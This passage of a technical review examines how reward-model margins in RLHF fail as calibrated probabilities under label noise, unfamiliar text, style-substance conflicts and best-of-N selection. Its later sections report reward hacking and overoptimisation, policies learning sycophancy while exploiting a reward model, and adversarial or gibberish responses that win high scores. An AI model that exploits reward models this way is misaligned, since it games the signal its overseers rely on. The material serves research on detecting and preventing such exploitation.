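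The formula printed in the paper's appendix omits the exponentials and divides each raw score by the sum of the four scores. With scores of 6, 4, 4 and 4, that gives the best response 33% instead of 71%. It would also make the probabilities depend on any arbitrary constant a developer adds to all the scores. The formula may be shorthand for the usual one, but if it describes the actual calculation, the ECE values don't measure the calibration of Bradley-Terry margins.

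### What happens to margins when labels are wrong

Deliberately corrupting the training labels is another way to learn what margins measure. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF after swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them at random. The two models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion), are much smaller than most reward models in current use. Wu trained each several times from different random starting points and tested it on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

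Such errors can easily go unnoticed. In a separate experiment in the same paper, 50 annotators chose between two responses and then had to justify their choice. In 200 trials, the screen showed them the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice. They failed to notice the swap in 91% of these trials.

The average margin in favour of the chosen response fell steadily as the share of swapped labels grew. The smaller model's accuracy changed much less, and stayed above 61% with 30% of the labels swapped. The theory of the log loss predicts this. If 80% of annotators prefer A and a random 10% of labels are swapped, 74% of the labels still favour A. The margin that minimises the loss shrinks, but its sign stays the same until half the labels are swapped.

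| Labels swapped | Labels favouring A, if 80% of annotators prefer it | Best margin for that pair | Measured loss of accuracy, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | – |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

Random noise in the labels also made the smaller model less confident in its individual predictions, as it should. With the original labels, the model was both confident and correct on 39% of the test pairs. When half the labels were swapped, this share fell to almost zero, and the share of confident errors did not rise.

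A fall in the average margin can therefore reveal random label errors in a dataset when accuracy would not. But a low average margin might also come from stronger regularisation, shorter training or many response pairs that are close in quality, so the developer needs to compare it with the average margin of a similar model trained on clean labels. Even the original HH-RLHF labels aren't clean. Wu cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the annotators, and estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels were already wrong.

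The average margin also doesn't give the error rate. In curves that Wu fitted to the results, DeBERTa's average margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped, while Gemma's did not halve until 32.6% were. Margins calibrated to the training labels would halve by the time 25% were swapped, because randomly swapping a quarter of the labels halves the distance between 50% and the share of labels favoring a response, and the log-odds shrink at least as fast. Gemma's slower decline suggests that its margins were on the wrong scale with the original labels, the swapped ones or both.

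Averages can also be very different at the same error rate, depending on which labels are wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins almost destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping those on the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact.

None of this shows that the margin for any particular pair is reliable. Multiplying every score by the same number would restore the average margin without correcting any comparison. When random noise removes the real signal, superficial patterns can still determine the order of the scores. With the original labels, the correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16. When half the labels were swapped, which left them with no information about preferences, the rank correlation was 0.39. The larger remaining margins therefore tended to favour longer responses.

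Systematic errors are harder to detect than random ones. If most annotators prefer fluent wrong answers, the average margin and the accuracy on test pairs labelled by the same annotators both stay high.

### When the answer can be checked

Such errors are visible in mathematics because a program can check the final answer. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) had a language model write several answers to each problem in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and scored them with an existing reward model. The scores of correct and incorrect answers overlapped substantially, and a non-trivial share of correct answers scored lower than incorrect answers to the same problem. The paper describes the reward model as poorly calibrated for mathematical correctness.

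Some of this overlap doesn't count against the margins. Scores from different prompts aren't comparable, so an incorrect answer to an easy problem may outscore a correct answer to a hard one without any margin having the wrong sign. A margin has the wrong sign only when an incorrect answer outscores a correct answer to the same problem.

Pukdee and colleagues then built a test set by pairing a random correct answer to each problem with the highest-scoring incorrect one, and kept only the pairs in which the correct answer led by at least 2 points. The scores of correct and incorrect answers still overlapped heavily, even though the correct answer scored higher in every remaining pair. These pairs can't show how often a margin of at least 2 is right, because that requires also counting the pairs in which the incorrect answer led by at least 2.

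Bai and colleagues found similar errors in 2022. Their reward model was right 86% of the time on a separate set of comparisons that tested helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but in three of its errors it scored a well-written but misleading response far above one that admitted ignorance. In the worst of these, the higher-scoring response was a detailed account of US presidential elections that gave the number of electoral votes needed to win as 250 instead of 270. The researchers note that people wrote this response, whereas all the training responses came from language models, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the error.

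Models trained to predict correctness can be miscalibrated too. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and its score can serve as an estimate of the chance that the solution will end in a correct answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) finds that these estimates were consistently higher than actual success rates. The errors were larger when a weaker language model wrote the solutions and on harder problems, such as those from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. This is partly because a strong model is more likely than a weak one to finish the same partial solution correctly, but the reward model gives both the same estimate. Further training on measured success rates largely removed the bias. If the reward model overestimates two partial solutions by the same amount, the difference between their scores is still right, so this kind of error affects absolute thresholds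 more than comparisons.

Style can lead a reward model to score the worse response higher. The hardest pairs in RM-Bench test whether a model can pick the factually better response despite misleading cues such as length and formatting. Peng and colleagues tested eight earlier reward models on these pairs, and three were right less than half the time. The least accurate, a 27-billion-parameter model, was right 42.1% of the time, though it had scored 94.3% on the original RewardBench. The Bradley-Terry formula never gives the higher-scoring response less than a 50% chance of being better, so no temperature can make this model's margins calibrated on the hard pairs.

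## What happens to margins on unfamiliar prompts and responses?

The argument that training turns margins into probabilities applies only to comparisons like those in the training data. The log loss does not include pairs unlike these, which researchers call out-of-distribution, so their margins do not affect it.

### Why the training data leave the margin open

Consider a simplified reward model that scores a response as a × substance + b × style. In every training pair, the better response is one unit ahead on both, and 88% of annotators prefer it. The margin on these pairs is a + b, so the loss is lowest whenever a and b add up to 2. Many settings do equally well:

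| a (substance) | b (style) | Margin when A leads on both | Margin when A leads on substance and B on style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 (88% for A) | 2 (88% for A) |
| 1 | 1 | 2 (88% for A) | 0 (50% for A) |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 (88% for A) | −1 (27% for A) |

All three settings are perfectly calibrated on the training distribution. They differ only on pairs that match a correct but plain response with a wrong but polished one, and the training data contain no such pairs.

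The margin also does not account for distance from the training data. Under the last setting, a response that leads by one unit on substance and four on style gets a margin of 6.5, which implies more than 99.8% confidence, although no training pair had so large a gap in style. A measure of epistemic uncertainty should become less confident where there is less evidence, but here the implied confidence rises. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the margin by a factor that grows with distance from the training data.

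### Translated and scrambled summaries

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) measured both accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar text. Its results are dated, since they come from a single DeBERTa reward model far smaller than most in current use, but later studies have mostly measured accuracy alone.

The model compared pairs of summaries, with the original text as the prompt. To make the material unfamiliar, the researchers machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish or German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

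| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The margins were already poorly calibrated in English. Translating the responses made their calibration worse, while translating only the prompts barely reduced accuracy and slightly improved calibration.

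If the model was overconfident in every bin, the ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so adding the ECE to accuracy gives average confidence. Under that assumption, average confidence was about 87% for English pairs, 86% with translated responses and 81% with translated prompts. Translating the responses therefore lowered accuracy by 6.6 points but confidence by only about one point. A temperature fitted on the English pairs would have lowered average confidence to roughly 72% for both English and translated responses, which is still about 6 points too high for the translated ones.

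LeVine and colleagues also varied the degree of unfamiliarity by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words with increasing probability. As the responses became more scrambled, accuracy fell before confidence did, so overconfidence was worst for mildly damaged responses. On heavily scrambled responses, confidence had dropped enough that calibration was better than on the original text. The translated responses behaved much like responses with a 15% chance of damage to each word.

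Good calibration on heavily scrambled text is not very useful, since a model can achieve it by giving each summary in a nonsensical pair about a 50% chance of being preferred. Mild damage is more dangerous, probably because the responses still look enough like ordinary summaries to get large margins.

Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy and confidence less than the researchers expected. One possible explanation is that both responses share the prompt, so any effect it has equally on both scores cancels in the margin. A less reassuring one is that the model scored the summaries mostly on how they read, and the source text had little effect.

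The level of the scores, which the margin leaves out, can help detect unfamiliar pairs. LeVine and colleagues used the quantity log(e^r(A) + e^r(B)), which is low when both scores are low. Scores of 3 and 1 give 3.1, and scores of 0 and −2 give 0.1, although the margin is 2 in both cases. This quantity distinguished English pairs from pairs with translated responses with an AUROC of 0.73, and from pairs with translated prompts with an AUROC of 0.63. On scrambled text, it detected unfamiliar pairs better than the model's confidence did. But preference data don't determine the level of the scores for each prompt, so the quantity might not detect unfamiliar pairs when computed from another reward model with exactly the same margins.

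The researchers say that random word changes do not represent any real shift in what users write, and that the original label may no longer hold once both summaries are badly scrambled. Machine translation can cause a milder version of the label problem by blurring a small difference in quality between two summaries. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from incorrect labels rather than the model.

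### Responses from language models absent from training

Developers often use reward models to score responses from language models newer than those that wrote the training data. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They trained reward models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 51,200 pairs of responses from 17 language models. The reward model ArmoRM, rather than people, labeled the pairs. They then tested the trained models on new prompts, on responses from four other language models, and on both together.

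The study measured agreement with ArmoRM's ranking by Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model scored 0.705 on new prompts with responses from familiar models, and 0.587 when the response models were also new. The share of pairs it ordered differently from ArmoRM rose from about 15% to 21%. The study measured accuracy and ranking, not calibration, and it treated ArmoRM's ranking as correct, although ArmoRM is also a reward model and makes errors.

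Hong and colleagues attribute the loss to the hidden state, the list of numbers that the final layer turns into a score. The margin can be written as

margin = |W| × |h(A) − h(B)| × cos ψ

where W is the weights of the final layer, h(A) and h(B) are the hidden states for the two responses, the bars denote the length of a vector, and ψ is the angle between W and the difference. The length of W stayed close to its starting value of 1. The distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses grew throughout training, and so did its variation from pair to pair. The typical length of a hidden state also differed between familiar and unfamiliar data. Unfamiliar text can therefore change the scale of the margins. If it doubles the distance between two hidden states without changing the angle, the margin doubles too, even though the model has no better evidence about which response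 people prefer.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss, the square of the average score in each training batch. It reduced the spread in hidden-state lengths and gave the best agreement with ArmoRM in every test. It is less clear why it works, because the penalty does not limit margins directly. Scores of 10 and −10, for example, average to zero and incur no penalty. Two other losses give mixed evidence for the explanation. One that pushes chosen and rejected scores further apart had consistently lower accuracy than the ordinary loss, as the explanation predicts. But one that divides each margin by the size of the two scores, which should also stop the inflation, did worse in every test.

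The team also examined an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, for signs of directions of variation that were rare in its training data. They computed the effective rank of its hidden states, which estimates how many independent directions the states vary in. The effective rank was 23 on the training data and 34 on the RM-Bench benchmark. With the penalty, it was about 33 on both, but overall accuracy on RM-Bench did not improve.

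### When style and substance conflict

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when substance favours one response and style favours the other. It contains a correct and an incorrect response to each of about 1,300 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code. GPT-4o wrote most of the correct responses and most of the incorrect ones. In chat, the incorrect responses contain planted factual errors that human annotators checked. In mathematics and code, known answers and software tests determine which response is correct.

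The researchers then produced three versions of every response: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting. Matching each correct version with each incorrect version gives nine comparisons per prompt. Three pair responses in the same style and form the normal subset. The other six are split between an easy subset, where the correct response has the more elaborate style, and a hard subset, where the incorrect one does.

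Factual correctness can have very little effect on a reward model's score. In one example, a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat scored 4.48, and the same sentence with "entanglement" wrongly replacing "superposition" scored 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average accuracy of the nearly 40 models in the 2024 evaluation. It was right on 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones. It was right on only 28.4% of the hard comparisons in mathematics and 30.7% of those in code.

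When accuracy is below 50%, the margins favour the worse response more often than not, and no temperature can correct their signs. Liu and colleagues measured only accuracy, but their result on the hard mathematics comparisons also implies a minimum calibration error. Because the implied confidence never falls below 50%, average confidence must exceed accuracy by at least 21.6 percentage points. Reversing every margin would not help a user who meets all kinds of pairs, since it would reduce accuracy on the easy subset from 89% to 11%. A useful correction has to depend on the difference in style, and a developer can fit one only with labelled pairs in which style and substance conflict.

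These labels record which response is correct rather than which one readers prefer. In the chat portion, concise responses average 40 tokens (words or parts of words), while formatted responses with a planted error average 489. Many readers might miss the error, so a margin in favour of the long response may still predict their choice. The benchmark's designers also set the hard subset at a third of the data, and such conflicts between style and correctness may be more or less common in practice.

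High accuracy on the hard subset alone does not show that a model attends to substance. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 69.4% on hard comparisons but only 57.5% on easy ones, as we would expect if it were biased towards plainer responses. A model that judges substance well should score highly on all three subsets.

Some newer models do. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.5% on the hard subset and 96.0% on average for its best model, an experimental version with 8 billion parameters. The standard version reached 86.5% and 92.8%. These remain among the highest published scores. For comparison, *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 91.5% for its own judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter language model.

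The Skywork team kept the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and changed the data. They trained on 26 million pairs curated jointly by annotators and language models. The annotators used search engines to check facts and language models to run code. An earlier Skywork model built on the same Llama-3.1-8B base had scored 49.3% on the hard subset. The data do not explain all of the improvement, since a Qwen3 model of the same size trained on the same pairs reached only 70.1%. The team did not report calibration, which high accuracy does not guarantee.

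The weakness persists in new models trained on older data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained Gemma 2 9B on the earlier Skywork dataset and scored 42.4% on the hard subset, then raised the score to 52.6% with a debiasing method. The penalty Hong and colleagues proposed had a similar effect.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Patterning in Practice*, ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
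| The same, after debiasing | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% |
| Hong and colleagues, ordinary training | 88.4% | 74.0% | 47.8% |
| The same, with the strongest penalty | 81.9% | 72.5% | 55.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, standard 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, experimental 8B | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

Both interventions raised accuracy on hard comparisons, lowered it on easy ones, and barely changed it on normal ones. Reducing b in the simplified model without increasing a would have the same effect, because the model would rely less on style but be no better at recognising substance. The new Skywork data, by contrast, improved accuracy on all three subsets.

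### Does harmless rewording change the preference?

A preference based on meaning should stay the same when a pair of responses is paraphrased. If a reward model gives the original pair a margin of 2 and the paraphrase a margin of −1, it has assigned probabilities of 88% and 27% to essentially the same preference, and they cannot both be right. Developers can check for such inconsistencies without human labels.

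*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered pairs from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some changes were mechanical, such as adding quotation marks or spaces around punctuation. Others imitated real variation, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and a few were deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of the better program. The study tested seven leading reward models and three LLM judges. Accuracy fell across models of all sizes, in many cases to below 50%. The reward model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

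One change exposed a shortcut in the benchmark. In its mathematics pairs, the correct response always puts the final answer in a box, and the incorrect one always puts it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%.

Wu and colleagues also found large changes in the raw scores in cases where the ranking stayed the same. Changes in raw scores can overstate the change in the margin, because both scores may move in the same direction. Accuracy, however, can hide changes in individual preferences. If rewording turns 10% of pairs from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 5 percentage points, although 15% of the preferences have flipped.

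To make scores more stable, the team trained a reward model with an added penalty on the squared difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. They trained both models in the table on human ratings of single responses, so neither is a Bradley-Terry model.

| Type of pair | Ordinary model: original | Ordinary model: reworded | With penalty: original | With penalty: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
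| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty lowered accuracy somewhat on the original pairs and raised it on the reworded ones, except in safety. It helped against many kinds of change, although the model had trained only on paraphrases. Paraphrasing alone lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 5 to 12 points. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues could not guarantee that all of them preserved the meaning, so some of the flipped preferences may be justified.

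*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searched for rewordings that flip a preference. One method finds the words that most affect each score and has GPT-4o replace them with similar ones, repeating until the preference flips. Another adds a warning to the better response and a reassuring phrase to the worse one. Both methods flipped preferences in two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, including the standard 8-billion-parameter version, which scores well on RM-Bench.

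The study does not show how common such flips are. It started with pairs that the models ranked correctly and kept only the successful reversals, so the baseline accuracy of 0% on altered pairs follows from how the pairs were selected. Some of the changes are also not clearly harmless. A reader might reasonably trust a response less if it comes with a warning that it may be misleading. In one of the printed paraphrases, a measured reply to someone who drinks to feel better opens with "Wow", which changes its tone.

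The study measures flips and how well a classifier can detect them, not calibration. The classifier uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a hidden state into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, it distinguished flipped paraphrased pairs from original pairs with 94.6% accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. A classifier given the raw hidden states reached 50.9%. The reward model's hidden states therefore contain information about the change that the margin does not reflect. However, because the comparison is with original text, the classifier may partly be detecting GPT-4o's rewriting rather than the error it caused.

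Correcting the scores was harder than detecting the changes. An adjustment learned from the same features restored the right order in 81.3% of the pairs with added phrases, but in only 20.5% of the paraphrased pairs. It also reversed some of the original pairs that the model had ranked correctly, about 4% in the added-phrase case and 6% in the paraphrase case.

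## What happens to margins when responses are selected or written to score highly?

Benchmarks fix their responses before a reward model scores them, but in best-of-N and RLHF, the scores determine which responses people see. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so any procedure that favours high scores also favours overrated responses.

### How selection inflates the winning score

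Suppose that each response's score is its true quality plus an error, and that across all responses to a prompt, quality and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest-scoring of 100 responses has an average score of 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55.

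To find out how good that response is, we need the expected quality of a response given its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for normally distributed errors. When quality and error both average zero, it becomes

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Both variances are 1 here, so the winner's expected quality is half its score, or 1.77. An average response has a score and quality of 0, so the winner's margin over it is 3.55. Read as log-odds, that margin implies that 97% of people would prefer the winner, or odds of about 35 to 1. The expected difference in quality is only 1.77, which corresponds to 85%, or odds of about 6 to 1.

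| Responses sampled | Average winning score | Its expected quality | Probability implied by the score | Probability implied by the quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 90% | 75% |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 97% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 99.0% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 99.6% | 94% |

The overestimate grows slowly with the number of responses, N, because the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, κ, never exceeds √(2 log N). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical bound to analyse best-of-N. Decision theorists call the effect the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives its size as (1 − h²) × σ × κ, where h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. For the best of 100 responses above, that is 0.5 × 1.41 × 2.51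 = 1.77. The overestimate is smaller when the reward model is more accurate, and would be 0.56 if the errors had a variance of 0.25 instead of 1.

### Why calibrated scores survive best-of-N

The scores in this example are wrong even without selection. A randomly picked response with a score of 2 has an expected quality of only 1. Selection makes the problem worse only because it favors responses with high scores, where the overestimate is largest.

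Suppose the developer halves every score, so that a response's expected quality given its score now equals the score. The same response wins, but its score and quality both average 1.77, so the score doesn't overestimate quality on average. This is because best-of-N chooses by score alone from independent draws. Once we know the winner's score, the fact that it beat 99 others adds no information about its quality.

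*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a broader version of this result in one of its proofs. If every response's score equals its expected quality given all the preference data, the chosen response's expected score equals its expected quality, as long as the selection rule uses only the data and the prompt.

That condition is much stronger than ordinary calibration, which requires scores to be right only on average over all the responses with the same score. Suppose half the responses scoring 2 are plain and have a quality of 3, while the other half are wordy and have a quality of 1. A score of 2 is then calibrated, and best-of-N draws the two kinds in equal proportion. RLHF can change that proportion. If adding words raises the score more easily than improving the substance does, the language model will learn to write wordy responses,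 and responses scoring 2 will then have a quality of 1. This change would not show up in labelled pairs from the original language model.

This kind of failure can happen without noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a predictive model is accurate, stable and calibrated on data from randomly assigned treatments, and the true outcomes contain no randomness. The treatment with the best predicted outcome has a true outcome of zero, even though its predicted outcome is comparable to the best any treatment can achieve. According to the paper, this happens because choosing the treatment with the best prediction moves the model to a different distribution of data, on which it performs much worse.

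Calibration protects against selection within the distribution where the developer measured it. For best-of-N, it must also hold among the responses to each prompt, where selection happens, and at the winners' very high scores.

### Calibration at the top of the ranking

Few responses in an ordinary test set resemble the winners of best-of-N. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the expected quality of the winner as

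V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

where u runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of responses to the same prompt that score lower, and Q(u) is the expected quality at that rank. The factor N × u^(N−1) puts nearly all the weight close to u = 1. With N = 64, about half the winners come from the top 1% of responses. Suppose that a reward model's confidence is perfect for 99% of responses and 50 percentage points too high for the top 1%. The average error over all responses is half a point, which few developers would notice. Over the winners of best-of-64, it is about 24 points.

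Under the formula, sampling more responses (increasing N) can lower quality only if Q(u) decreases somewhere, meaning that some higher-ranked responses are worse on average than lower-ranked ones.

How much best-of-N selection improves quality depends largely on how common very large reward model errors are. Gui and colleagues analyse the case where quality has an upper limit and errors are independent of it. With normally distributed errors, the quality of the highest-scoring response keeps rising towards the limit as N grows. With Laplace errors, which are more often large, it levels off above the average. With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are far more common, it eventually falls back to the average, so best-of-N does no better than choosing at random.

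For example, suppose quality has a standard normal distribution and errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed. Expected quality is then about 1 for a response that scores 4, about 0.4 for one that scores 10, and about 0.2 for one that scores 20. Very high quality is so much rarer than very large errors that an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. A response that scores 20 is therefore probably worse than one that scores 4, despite its margin of 16.

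Earlier work found a similar problem in RLHF. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model may not help. A language model can raise its average score without limit by very occasionally producing a hugely overrated response, while staying close to the starting model and gaining no quality. They tested two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. But their reassuring results for light-tailed errors assume that the errors are independent of quality, which they note is probably not true in practice.

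Gui and colleagues show that even normally distributed errors can make best-of-N worse than random choice if the errors are not independent of response quality. When errors are largest on poor responses, the highest scores can go to poor responses with large positive errors. In one simulated case where quality fell for this reason, the scores still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

They also looked for failures in real data, using 13 reward models on five tasks from a public 2024 dataset with 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses was no worse than average. The six exceptions all involved writing code. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 7.6 percentage points with Nemotron-340B and by 17.1 points with InternLM2-7B. Limiting N, the number of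 responses to choose from, raised correctness by about 9 points in these six cases, when the limit was chosen on half the labelled data and tested on the other half. Ordinary ranking accuracy identified the cases that needed a limit almost as well as a direct measure of quality at the top of the ranking. But a pool of 32 responses can't reveal a failure that appears only at N = 1,000.

### When training changes the policy

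Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation in 2022, with GPT-3 models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used each proxy either to select responses by best-of-N, with N as high as 60,000, or to train a language model with reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores throughout.

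The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the gain in gold score followed the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected responses have moved from the starting model's usual output. The gain peaks at d = α / 2β. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β log d). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score started to fall at a larger d.

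Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy to minimise the log loss on held-out comparisons, much as in temperature scaling, but the proxy and gold scores still diverged. Independent normal errors alone can't explain why the gold score fell, because with such errors it would rise by a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy score. The team attributes the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. Best-of-60,000 sampling draws from the original language model, but few responses in a held-out set of 10,000 comparisons are as extreme as the ones it selects, so there is little evidence with which to calibrate their scores.

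Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. They varied the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000. Best-of-N's highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of this number, so each tenfold increase in data added slightly less than the one before. A plain logarithm fitted some of the results almost as well. Their theory also implies that developers should let the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because optimising beyond that doesn't improve quality and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

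Other recent studies have followed the gap during reinforcement learning. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, split their preference data in two, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train a language model and the other to check it. With an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the checking score began to fall after about 1,500 steps. An ensemble delayed the fall slightly, and a penalty on uncertain scores delayed it to about 3,000 steps. The true decline may have started earlier, because reward models trained on similar data can share errors. (*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, by Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), warns that such penalties help only if the estimated uncertainty matches the real errors.)

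A proxy score can rise during training even when true quality doesn't improve. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The researchers had designed the proxy to reward surface features such as length, so the study demonstrates the effect but doesn't show how quickly a learned reward model would fail.

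Retraining the reward model on the language model's new responses can close the gap, but perhaps only briefly. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained a proxy to predict an expert model's scores and updated it repeatedly during reinforcement learning. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, but overoptimisation returned within 200 steps each time. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was much more robust.

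One result is more encouraging for tasks with checkable answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge's calibrated probability that an answer is correct as the reward, and measured its calibration on answers that a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, produced during training. The ECE over 25,600 answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same model. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below true accuracy throughout training, so the language model never learned to inflate it.

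This shows that calibration can survive some change in the policy. But the run lasted only 100 steps, and in 57% of the groups of eight answers compared in training, the answers were all right or all wrong, which left the language model little to learn from. Training may therefore have optimized the reward less than a longer run would. The result also comes from a judge that predicted whether an answer was correct, rather than which of two responses people would prefer.

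Calibration affects training as well as the final scores. *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on a reward model for software-engineering agents, shows that calibration errors carry over into each policy update. If attempts that score 0.7 succeed only half the time, the algorithm reinforces them as though they succeeded 70% of the time. The paper predicts that larger calibration errors will make training less stable.

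### Adversarial responses

Reinforcement learning finds a reward model's errors as a by-product of raising the score. Researchers also search for these errors deliberately, to learn how bad they can be and whether further training removes them.

Reward models often fail on responses that exploit their weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of responses, one good and one designed to exploit the scoring. On average, the models scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. In the worst category that the paper cites, one model did so in only 21.4%. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

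An automatic search can find errors much more reliably. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) searched for poor responses that a reward model scores highly. A response counted as a success if the reward model scored it above an alternative that the judge considered better.

| Reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
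| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

All three models were among the best on RewardBench at the time. According to the human judges, the margins had the wrong sign in most of these pairs. The figures don't measure how often such responses occur in ordinary use. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the large gap between the human judges and Llama 405B suggests that some responses misled Llama 405B too, a possibility the researchers raise.

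Most of the errors were specific to one reward model. Responses that caused errors in one Nemotron model did not cause them in the other, and transfer involving the Skywork model was weak. In a related test, higher disagreement between two reward models went with lower quality on adversarial responses (correlation −0.70), but there was almost no correlation on ordinary ones (−0.05).

Exploitation can carry over between domains, though. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a language model trained to exploit a reward model on code also became more sycophantic, although nothing in its training directly rewarded sycophancy. A detector trained to spot exploitation in one domain also helped suppress it in others.

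Even leading reward models can score nonsense text above good reference answers, as Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*.

Retraining a reward model on adversarial examples helps. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs in which the adversarial response was the rejected one, trained a new reward model from scratch, and repeated the process. After two rounds, their search for adversarial responses no longer succeeded. Language models trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so an ordinary benchmark would not have shown most of the benefit. The process took three times as much computation as standard RLHF, and adding many more adversarial examples made the results worse, perhaps because they were too similar to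 one another.

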